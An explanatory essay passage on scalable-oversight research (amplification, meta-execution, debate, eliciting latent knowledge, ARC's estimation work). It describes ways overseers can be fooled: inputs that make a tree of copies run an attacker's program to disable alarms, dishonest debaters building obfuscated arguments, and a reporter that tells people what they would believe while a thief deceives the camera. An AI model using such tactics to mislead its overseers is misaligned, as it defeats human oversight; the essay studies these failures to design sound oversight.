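Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the weights change, without writing out the full table of those changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to design with it. If each copy begins the day knowing only arithmetic, learns algebra by the evening, and then disappears, Yudkowsky couldn't see how the copies would invent the method except by running, step by step, a program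 that contained the understanding they lacked. A copy with good values could refuse to write down the next symbol, but wouldn't know when to refuse, because the copy couldn't tell whether the method was serving a good purpose or a bad one.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that a system becomes misaligned because of particular kinds of optimisation inside it. He planned to start with weak agents that do none of the dangerous kinds, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat. To keep the system safe under this plan, somebody has to recognise dangerous optimisation, though nobody has to understand calculus. Recognising it from inside the tree may be just as hard as understanding calculus, because a dangerous search can start from questions that each look harmless.

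Yudkowsky also questioned whether the tree could keep getting better. He imagined a network that plays Go and finds slightly better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to directly produce the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, continue running it from there, and repeat. This would stop helping once the original network no longer improved with extra time, because the network has no outside measure of whether its moves are getting better. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model for amplification, but AlphaGo can always be checked against the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

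People in a tree have no such rules and must rely on their own judgement. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. If the tree overcame this limit by searching for whatever its members approved of, he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them.

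Yudkowsky liked the proposal's use of imitation. People can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of a decent person would do only what that person would do. But imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great player than one whose moves a scholar can't tell from that player's. Yudkowsky concluded that a model able to imitate people exactly would be dangerously powerful, while a cruder imitation might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy.

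Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He relied on a smarter overseer who could look inside the agent and notice the phone signals, and who could identify situations where the agent was likely to fail. He wrote that he would largely accept that he was "doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either task was impossible. The defence of small steps therefore depends on informed oversight, which requires an overseer that knows what the agent knows.

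The dispute came up again in 2025, after a researcher proposed handing alignment work to AI systems. He imagined a three-month simulation of Yudkowsky that starts many copies of itself, which together match the output of a six-month simulation. A critic answered that some calculations have to happen in order, and that extra workers can't speed these up much unless their number grows exponentially. For example, one person can go through a list of 50 zeros and ones and keep track of whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. But a standard two-layer circuit, which processes the whole list at once, needs about 563 trillion gates in its first layer.

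The critic added that if the simulations take turns instead, each must fit everything it has learned into the notes it leaves for the next. Both limits disappear if each simulation acts as a single logic gate, but then nothing guarantees that the safety of the parts carries over to the whole. The proposer replied that he had only meant to illustrate how safety might survive several handovers, and didn't expect this method to scale efficiently.

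In theory, HCH avoids the first limit because an ideal tree can be exponentially large. A real system has to compress the tree by distillation, and Christiano told Dai that many branches would get stuck because the model couldn't learn to handle them.

### An input that works like a program

One entrant in Christiano's prize contest for criticisms of his approach described an attack that doesn't require misleading anybody. People with pointers can carry out any program, so an attacker could try to write an input that makes the tree run a program the attacker chose.

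Suppose a company asks the system to recommend a setting for its alarms and gives it a long technical document to consult. The document says the right setting is the number produced by applying 40 rules to a table until none of them applies. Each copy gets one rule and one entry and applies the rule correctly. The rules and the table make up a program, and the number it produces switches the alarms off. No copy has read a magic phrase or a persuasive argument, and each has done a small, reasonable task well.

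The entrant accepted that a tree could refuse to follow such instructions, but it is notoriously hard to build a complicated system that can't be made to run arbitrary programs. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues systems that turned out to have this ability by accident, and notes that attackers often exploit such accidents in software. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker adds no code but makes the computer jump between fragments of existing code that together form a new program. In meta-execution, the copies' harmless habits could serve as the fragments.

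Limiting the number of operations doesn't help much. If the tree is allowed 10⁹ operations and needs 100 to carry out one step of the attacker's program, the program can still run for ten million steps.

Saunders added that small views might make the attack harder to notice. Somebody who read the whole manual might wonder why it contained such an odd procedure, but a copy who sees one rule has no reason to. Small views may therefore make the whole system less secure even as they make each member more secure. Designers may have to accept that the tree can run any program, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely succeed.

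One defender of HCH thought that a group of people could be trusted if someone told them not to run arbitrary programs. A sceptic replied that this claim relied heavily on the instruction, and that human societies often do things no intelligent person would have decided on. The instruction is also hard for a person inside the tree to obey, because following one rule of a manual looks exactly like carrying out one step of a program.

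Trouble could also arise without an attacker. Christiano worries that habits and ideas will spread through the group, and that the ones best at spreading will become more common until some act like agents with their own aims. He thinks applying the same protections to groups as well as to individuals could probably deal with this, but he admits that the subject is confusing and that the tools to analyse it don't exist.

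### Adding a second system to check the first

If no copy can see what the tree as a whole is doing, a second system could examine the transcript of every question and answer in the tree. Maggie Hayes's post *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) describes Christiano's idea for such a system, called the Filter. One part, Info, works out the most useful way to tell whether the results are harmful, and the other part, Trouble, applies that test.

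Hayes illustrates this with a welfare team that has an excellent record and judges plans by its own measures of well-being. By those measures, the best plan it has ever found is to turn everybody's skin blue. A human council thinks of a plausible reason for the plan and approves it, and the results are terrible. The Filter could have stopped the plan by consulting information that the team's measures left out, such as medical data or what people have written over the centuries about changes to their bodies.

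Suppose the tree gives a bad answer once in 10,000 runs, and checking an answer takes ten times as much work as producing it. A check then has about ten times as many chances to go wrong, so it fails about once in 1,000 runs. A single check is therefore less reliable than the tree, but the system could run three checks and go with the majority. If the checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is about 3 × (10⁻³)², or 3 in a million. The answer and its three checks together take 31 times as much work as the answer alone.

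Engineers have tried something similar with software. Shape of Code (2026), a blog about software engineering, traces the idea to a 1978 proposal called N-version programming, in which several independently written versions of a program do the same job. With three versions, a vote gives the right answer whenever only one is wrong. The method relies on the versions containing different mistakes, but copies of Hugh are likely to make the same ones.

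| How the three checks fail | Chance that at least two fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 3 in 1,000,000 |
| One failure in ten affects all three | about 1 in 10,000 |
| An attacker has found a text that fools Hugh every time | certain |

Even a modest overlap between the checks' mistakes removes most of the benefit of using several checks, and an attacker will look for inputs on which all of them fail. The checks could use different questions, people or models, but someone would still have to find out how much their mistakes differ, including on inputs nobody has thought of yet.

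Hayes requires the Filter to dominate whatever system it checks, so the Filter must already be universal. If the Filter also consists of people with small views, it needs the ability that the sceptics say such people lack. Hayes says that the idea barely exists and that nobody has yet defined Info, Trouble or "problematic".

### Why small inputs conflict with universality

Christiano says, in introducing *Towards formalizing universality*, that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. Meta-execution is a form of HCH, so its members have to know enough to dominate the programs they oversee, even though they receive only small messages for their protection.

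The sentence about the children shows how this can fail. Suppose a neural translator has read the whole passage, and we can reasonably ascribe to it 90% confidence in one of the two readings. The overseer's copies have seen only phrases, and their combined estimate is 50%. An engineer who knows the translator is usually right will trust its estimate over the overseer's, so the overseer doesn't dominate the translator. If Hugh had read the passage himself, he might have been just as sure as the translator.

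By a rough calculation, the limit on size could be tight. Suppose that each word of a message could be any of 30 likely continuations. That gives about 24 million possible five-word messages, 729 million of six words, and 3.5 × 10²⁹ of 20 words. Five-word messages therefore stay below the 10⁸ questions that Christiano felt fairly safe relying on, while an ordinary 20-word sentence comes close to the 10³⁰ that worried him. His measure depends on how probable a question is, not on its length, so a long but common question could still be safe. Even so, he probably would not trust a person to read many of the things that experts notice only in a whole sentence, a proof or a person's history.

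Small messages can work only if some message size is both small enough to be safe and large enough for the person to use the relevant knowledge. Such a size clearly exists for adding numbers or looking up facts, but Dai's argument suggests that there may not be one for translation. More rounds of amplification don't obviously help, because they combine what the copies can already say about small pieces, which doesn't include Hugh's feel for a sentence.

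To get around this, Dai suggested that the overseer could train ordinary models on whatever data was available and consult them as tools. A network would then do the translation, and people would only direct it. Christiano agreed that the final system might look something like that, but he said that amplification would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of the network's reasoning, because otherwise nobody could oversee it. The overseer would therefore still need some way to regain the knowledge lost by restricting it to small messages.

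In October 2016, Christiano first published his case for meta-execution as a protection against attacks. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note, but *Universality and security amplification* says that meta-execution can't itself supply the skills that nobody can break into parts, or a theory of which searches are dangerous. The paper also leaves open whether people limited to the simplest questions could reason their way to arbitrarily high levels of capability or would get stuck.

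Ascription universality doesn't limit the size of the messages people may read. An overseer made up of people who read whole documents could use far more of what they know, and might come closer to meeting the definition. But those people would also be exposed to the threats and persuasive arguments that meta-execution was supposed to keep away from them.

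## The view that some sound reasoning cannot be explained step by step

Even if the people in the tree could judge every small step perfectly, the overseer might still know less than the program it oversees. The program may be right for a reason that nobody can break into steps small enough for a person to judge, or the reasoning may have so many steps that nobody can find the one that matters.

This objection comes largely from work on debate, another way to build a strong overseer out of limited human judgement.

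### What perfect debaters could do

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side can win only if the other loses.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first debater traces through the function to defend it. The second picks out one step, a call to a library, and says the library behaves differently in the version the company runs. The judge can check the version number in a minute, without reading the rest of the change.

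A debate can cover a very long argument this way because it follows only one path through the argument. Suppose a false argument has a million steps. The honest debater says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Each extra round doubles the length of argument the debate can handle.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe this includes problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

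Christiano therefore listed debate between perfect debaters as a candidate for the idealised version of universality. Many hard problems have the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?", and complexity theorists call each switch between "there is" and "for every" an alternation. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he hoped that a debate of n rounds would dominate any beliefs one could ascribe to a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. He also hoped that overseeing the debate would take only a slightly longer debate. The size of this increase matters if people want to stack overseers. If each new overseer needed twice as many rounds as the one below it, the twentieth would need about half a million times as many as the first, but if each needed one more round, the twentieth would need only 19 more.

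All this assumes that the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake.

### A mistake that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, using physics questions. They chose judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but weak at physics. Their *Debate update* (2020) reports that dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant partway through. New rules addressed this. One let a debater question the opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, which exposed any later change of meaning.

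Under the new rules, a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find, including the debater. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had studied.

Their simplest illustration uses the number RSA-2048, whose prime factors nobody has published. The honest debater says the number is composite and proves it with a standard test that does not find the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But a debater who could always identify a false one could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the process with smaller and smaller ranges.

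There is a general recipe. To defend a false claim P, choose a statement B that is as likely to be true as false, and replace P with two claims:

- if B is true, then P is true
- if the first claim is true, then P is true

A false claim P can be split into two claims, "if B, then P" and "if not B, then P", where B is some other statement. Together they imply P, so one of them must be false, but nobody can tell which without settling whether B is true. Splitting each new claim in the same way, for ten rounds in total, produces 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Someone who can't settle any of the statements used to split the claims should consider each claim about 99.9% likely.

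An argument might have 1,000 steps, each of which people judge 99.9% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the argument comes from the recipe, the chance is zero. If the steps share a single weak assumption, so that they all fail together or not at all, the chance is 99.9%. The judgements of the individual steps are the same in all three cases, so the judge can't use them to tell which case she is in.

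Spot checks don't help much either. If an obfuscated argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, a single random check will find it one time in 1,000, and a judge who checks 100 different steps will still miss it nine times in ten. When she misses it, every step she has checked is right, as it would be in an honest argument.

The honest debater could try to debate the argument's structure. This might work with RSA-2048, because the debater can explain to a judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. But a physicist may distrust an argument only because she has solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy. Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate can convey such a reason.

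They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only the conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. Roughly, these are the conclusions whose whole proof a debater could write down and a judge could check, with some help from random choices. But if the proof is short enough to write down, a model that imitates a human judge could read it, and there would be little need for a debate.

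### The same mistake in a tree of people

HCH and meta-execution can go wrong even without a dishonest debater. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether RSA-2048 is prime. He splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and, for each range, asks a helper whether it contains a factor. Each helper knows that a random range is very unlikely to contain one and answers "almost certainly not". Hugh combines these 1,000 sensible answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

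In an ideal tree with an unlimited budget, the helpers would search every range and find the factors. In a real system, a distilled model replaces most of the tree and answers questions it can't settle. A reply under *Debate update* calls this the amplification counterpart of an obfuscated argument, and adds that nobody can always tell a bad way of splitting a question from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. Meta-execution may make this harder because, as Saunders pointed out, small views hide strange overall plans.

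The overseer then fails the test of dominance, much as it did with the neural translator. If it can't find a fault in either of two long arguments, one for a program's answer and one against, it reports a 50% chance that the answer is right. It does so even if the program relies on patterns that can't be explained step by step and is usually right.

### Writing the whole argument down

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave one reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their form of debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

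*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, explains the procedure using the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater carries out the review and writes down every step. When the instructions call for judgement, such as whether a study has clear flaws, it writes down its prediction of what a human expert would say. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong. The judge checks that step, and if the step is correct, the first debater wins. Settling the debate takes only one human judgement, however long the review is.

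Writing out every step avoids obfuscation because each step is simple enough for an honest opponent to check, so the opponent can go through them all and find the bad one. The disadvantage is length, since a model may answer in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that people could judge might be as long as the entire training data.

One remedy is for the first debater to write the short version and expand only the step that its opponent disputes. If the short version has a million steps and each expands into a million human-sized ones, this takes two million steps instead of a trillion. But it brings back the original problem, because the opponent may not know which of the million short steps to dispute.

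The post suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can answer such questions. For RSA-2048, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater where the factors of the product lie. The opponent knows the answer, so it can expose a copy that only pretends to know it. However, for some problems nobody knows how to make a realistic test question together with its answer. A commenter pointed out that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply conceded that one would then have to show that the test question was as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to do this in a useful way.

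### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took another approach in 2025. Their protocol no longer requires anyone to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
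3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false among the subclaims. If these new probabilities shift the answer in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points, and if they shift it the other way, the prover loses points.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the probability the estimator gave it.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

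The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose that the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false, which is consistent with its view that the whole claim is false. The prover has to pick a subclaim where the estimator is wrong, but will most likely pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point, and the prover gains almost nothing.

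An honest prover must also be able to beat a dishonest estimator. If the estimator lies about the main question, it must either contradict itself in a later round or face the human judge at the end. The stakes rise each round, so the prover's eventual gain outweighs its earlier losses. But this works only if the estimator can't split one big lie into many tiny ones. In an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, it could move from "certainly true" to "certainly false" by taking a tenth of a percentage point off at each step, and the prover would gain almost nothing by pointing to any single step.

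Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by assuming stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a drug works if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To overturn the result, 17 of those 66 studies would have to be reversed. That is about a quarter of them, so ρ is about 4. If the estimator is completely wrong about the drug, its estimate for at least one study must be off by about 25 percentage points. For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000.

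Their main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth to which the prover keeps splitting claims.

- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, some estimator holds its average score to at most the fraction of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

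So a prover does best by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, and a dishonest prover gains nothing by making a fragile argument.

The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims. Splitting a 1,000-step proof into halves ten times keeps q at 2, but ρ is then also 2 at every level, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over the ten levels. So the prover's reward for honesty is as weak as if the judge had picked steps at random. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The construction in the theorem's proof uses the true answers, so in practice developers would depend on training to find one.

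An early version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and they are co-authors on the revised paper of July 2026.

The stability requirement excludes true conclusions for which the prover has only fragile arguments. The protocol can't distinguish these from false conclusions, the difficulty Barnes and Christiano had raised, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker such as Lean could handle mathematics, and that debate could handle claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. But many practical arguments outside mathematics are also long and fragile. For instance, an argument that a computer network is secure may fail if one machine out of 1,000 has a known password.

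### How many steps somebody has to check

Later work has weakened some of the assumptions but still requires redundancy. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have a second debater either object that an argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses, or pick a subclaim at random with carefully chosen probabilities, so it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies claimed to support it don't, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. With three levels of such splits, one debate catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64, and about 300 debates catch it 99% of the time, whereas the full tree has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom.

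Unlike the 2025 theorem, this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best policy whatever the other does.

The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not inspect. To be right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, the judge and an honest helper together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers from the black box. For 1,000 separate steps that must all hold, being right 90% of the time takes at least 800 answers. A helper who knew where to look could need fewer answers, but nobody knows where to look in an obfuscated argument.

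In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes that one of two equally capable systems tells the truth. They describe protocols that need only one, untrusted system, as long as changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against one person's mistake, but a 1,000-step argument in which three people judge each step still fails if a single step is false.

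Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work such checks take by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, much as Hugh can return to an earlier snapshot of a copy. The AI can't fit its answer to earlier questions because it no longer remembers them. In their test, the checker needed a median of about 76 answers to verify computations that used up to 67 million. The answers came from a program that recognises handwritten digits, and Guan and colleagues built the computations to be robust. The test therefore shows how much redundancy can reduce the checking needed, but not how often real arguments contain it.

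### Whether learned intuition is the usual case

These results help only if what AI systems know can usually be explained step by step. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning through implications and knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. Debate deals with the first kind. They believe experts are justified in being 90% sure of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert's concepts compress a great deal of experience, and the expert may trust them only because they have worked before.

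Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in what it has learned than in how much it can compute. If AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, they think it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise credits AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. If this is typical, the 2025 theorem leaves out much of what matters, because it requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim in a human-sized argument, and a system that predicts a protein's shape directly from its sequence may know none of those answers.

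Lechner and colleagues also study how debaters learn what a judge will accept. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. For any d above 1, they also construct a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times.

A more hopeful view is that intuition is only a short form of reasoning that people could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI's intuition are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning in steps people can follow should exist and be only polynomially longer. But that could still be too long to use,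 since a million steps squared is a trillion. And people who carried out the steps might only be emulating the AI, without learning anything about proteins.

Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct outside a few special subjects, which is a better reason for hope. Whoever builds one has to spread a small chance of error evenly over many claims. Prime factors make this easy because there is nothing halfway between knowing a factor and not knowing it. A commenter on the post thought that a model lying about a translation would probably contradict itself fairly soon, even if it had learned the language just from reading it. If so, an honest debater could find the contradiction without being able to explain how it translates.

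An honest debater can also defend an intuition by citing its track record. "This method was right in 95 of 100 similar cases" is a stable argument because it still holds if several cases are thrown out, and a judge can check any of them. The same kind of evidence could support an intuition about proteins, a translation, or the alien matrix method that Christiano imagined. Debate can establish the record, but the judge still has to decide whether it applies to claims that nobody can check, such as Ramanujan's unproved theorems.

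## The view that oversight should not depend on human understanding

If a program has learned things that nobody can explain in small steps, an overseer made up of people may never learn them. In 2020 Christiano was still looking for ways to help people learn what a program had learned, but by 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, was looking for algorithms that could work out how a network behaves from an explanation no person could follow.

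### Helping people learn what the data teach

Suppose forecasters have a record of past questions and their outcomes and want to answer questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on the record and trust its answers to the new questions. Christiano pointed out that those answers depend partly on accidents of training, such as a preference for small weights, and may differ from what a person would conclude after studying the same record.

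He called his alternative learning the prior. Let Z be some background material, such as a few pages of assumptions and rules for extrapolating trends. People judge how plausible Z is in itself. They also take Z as given and forecast individual past questions, and a model f learns to imitate these forecasts. A computer then searches for the Z with the highest score:

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over all past questions x with outcomes y

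Suppose people find one set of assumptions 100 times as plausible as another. They give each of 20 past outcomes a probability of 60% using the first set and 80% using the second. The outcomes are then (0.8/0.6)²⁰, or about 315, times as probable under the second set, which makes that set about 3 times as plausible as the first overall. People use it to answer the new questions, and nobody has to think about more than one past question at a time.

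A few pages can't hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore suggested expanding Z into a library, perhaps trillions of words long, which a second model would write piece by piece on request. People would judge it through amplification or debate and see only the passages that mattered. He thought finding a good library might be much harder than training a network directly, and that the approach might fail for basic philosophical reasons.

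A reader also pointed out that checking a sample of answers can miss rare failures. A model that gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing a check of 1,000 answers by its developers and a 63% chance of causing a disaster in the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that such failures need a separate remedy.

Learning the prior keeps universality's requirement that the overseer learn whatever the program learned from the data, and people still judge what was learned. But nobody has to ascribe beliefs to the program, because people get that knowledge from the data separately.

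### The diamond in the vault

A year later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, tried to get the knowledge from the model itself. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and both would produce the same video. The AI could hardly predict the video in the second case without representing the trick somewhere, so it seems to know that the diamond is gone.

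Developers could add a component called a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds the model's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

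| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and deceives the camera | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Only the first two kinds of case can appear in training, since people can't label the third correctly. If people mislabel any of those cases, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their errors.

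Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested each possible remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail. They concluded that amplification and debate would not be enough even if both worked as intended. AI assistants could help people do science and so understand more of what the model understands, but training might find knowledge that science could reach only with far more computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this as a gap between what a model can understand through gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by small adjustments, and what can be understood through inquiry that humans can follow.

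Learning the prior might close that gap by having people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best. But the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", and then people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while a translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predicting model, and the model of a person doesn't, so the human simulator would be simpler if the predicting model were large enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond and one without it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with what really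 happened. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

This problem keeps the core of universality, that people should be able to find out what the program knows, but it covers only plain questions with unambiguous answers, not every bounded quantity. People also don't need to understand the program's reasoning. For example, a person who hears that the diamond will be gone can reject the plan without knowing how the thief gets in.

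### Estimates built from arguments

ARC's next line of work did not rely on answers in words. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether an algorithm could take an argument about a mathematical quantity as input and produce a sensible estimate of that quantity, even if the argument was not a proof.

Mathematicians often make such estimates. Let N be one billion, and consider the whole numbers between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, and the range contains a trillion numbers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. We may be unable to prove that there are between 500 and 2,000, but a count outside those bounds would be astonishing. The estimate relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until somebody gives an argument that they are related.

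Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y that such an algorithm, G, produces from a set of arguments Π. They compare G to a program that checks proofs, since G only works out what the given arguments imply and doesn't look for new ones. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, G should estimate 90, an average of 4.5 for each digit. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After 20 such proofs, the estimate equals the exact answer, 78.

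They propose that G should never be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is a part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

After the first proof, G should expect its estimate after the second to be 90.5, the same as its present estimate. If it already expected the later estimate to be 90, its present estimate should be 90 too.

The dominance condition has a similar form, since it requires the engineer's estimate of a quantity to equal the estimate she expects from the overseer. But dominance involves two parties and the beliefs that somebody ascribes to a program. The new law compares one algorithm with itself and uses written arguments instead of beliefs, so nobody has to decide what a program believes or from whose viewpoint to judge.

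A second law, error orthogonality, comes closer to dominance. It requires G's error about Y to be unrelated to any estimate G could make of another quantity from arguments it already has. In the earlier example, the overseer ignored the program's signal, so anyone could partly predict its errors from that signal. An estimator that ignored such a signal among its arguments would break the law in the same way. But the law covers only the arguments in Π. If the program knows a fact that no argument in Π reflects, G can satisfy both laws without its estimates reflecting that fact, so ARC still needs a way to get the program's knowledge into Π.

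The laws are also hard to use, because an estimator might cheat by detecting questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the laws with a test that requires G's errors to average zero over a known collection of problems. For one kind of problem, they proved that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, even a simple estimator that passes the test is intractable to compute. For another, estimating the permanent of a matrix, they found an estimator that passed but sometimes gave a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

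### Doing at least as well as sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a goal that it could measure. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on random inputs, which works badly when failures are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one case. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

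A person can understand that structure, but ARC expects real networks to have structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read the explanation and calculate the estimate.

In the 2025 version of its Matching Sampling Principle, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most some fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC has the algorithm estimate the average in a randomly chosen context that the explanation cannot depend on.

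Michael Winer, who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) but speaks only for himself, gives a more modest version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026). He says that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator should match sampling on average over random networks of that type. His working definition of "mechanistic" is never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

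He illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(6) is +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(8) is −1 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over all these numbers, after evaluating λ for only m of them.

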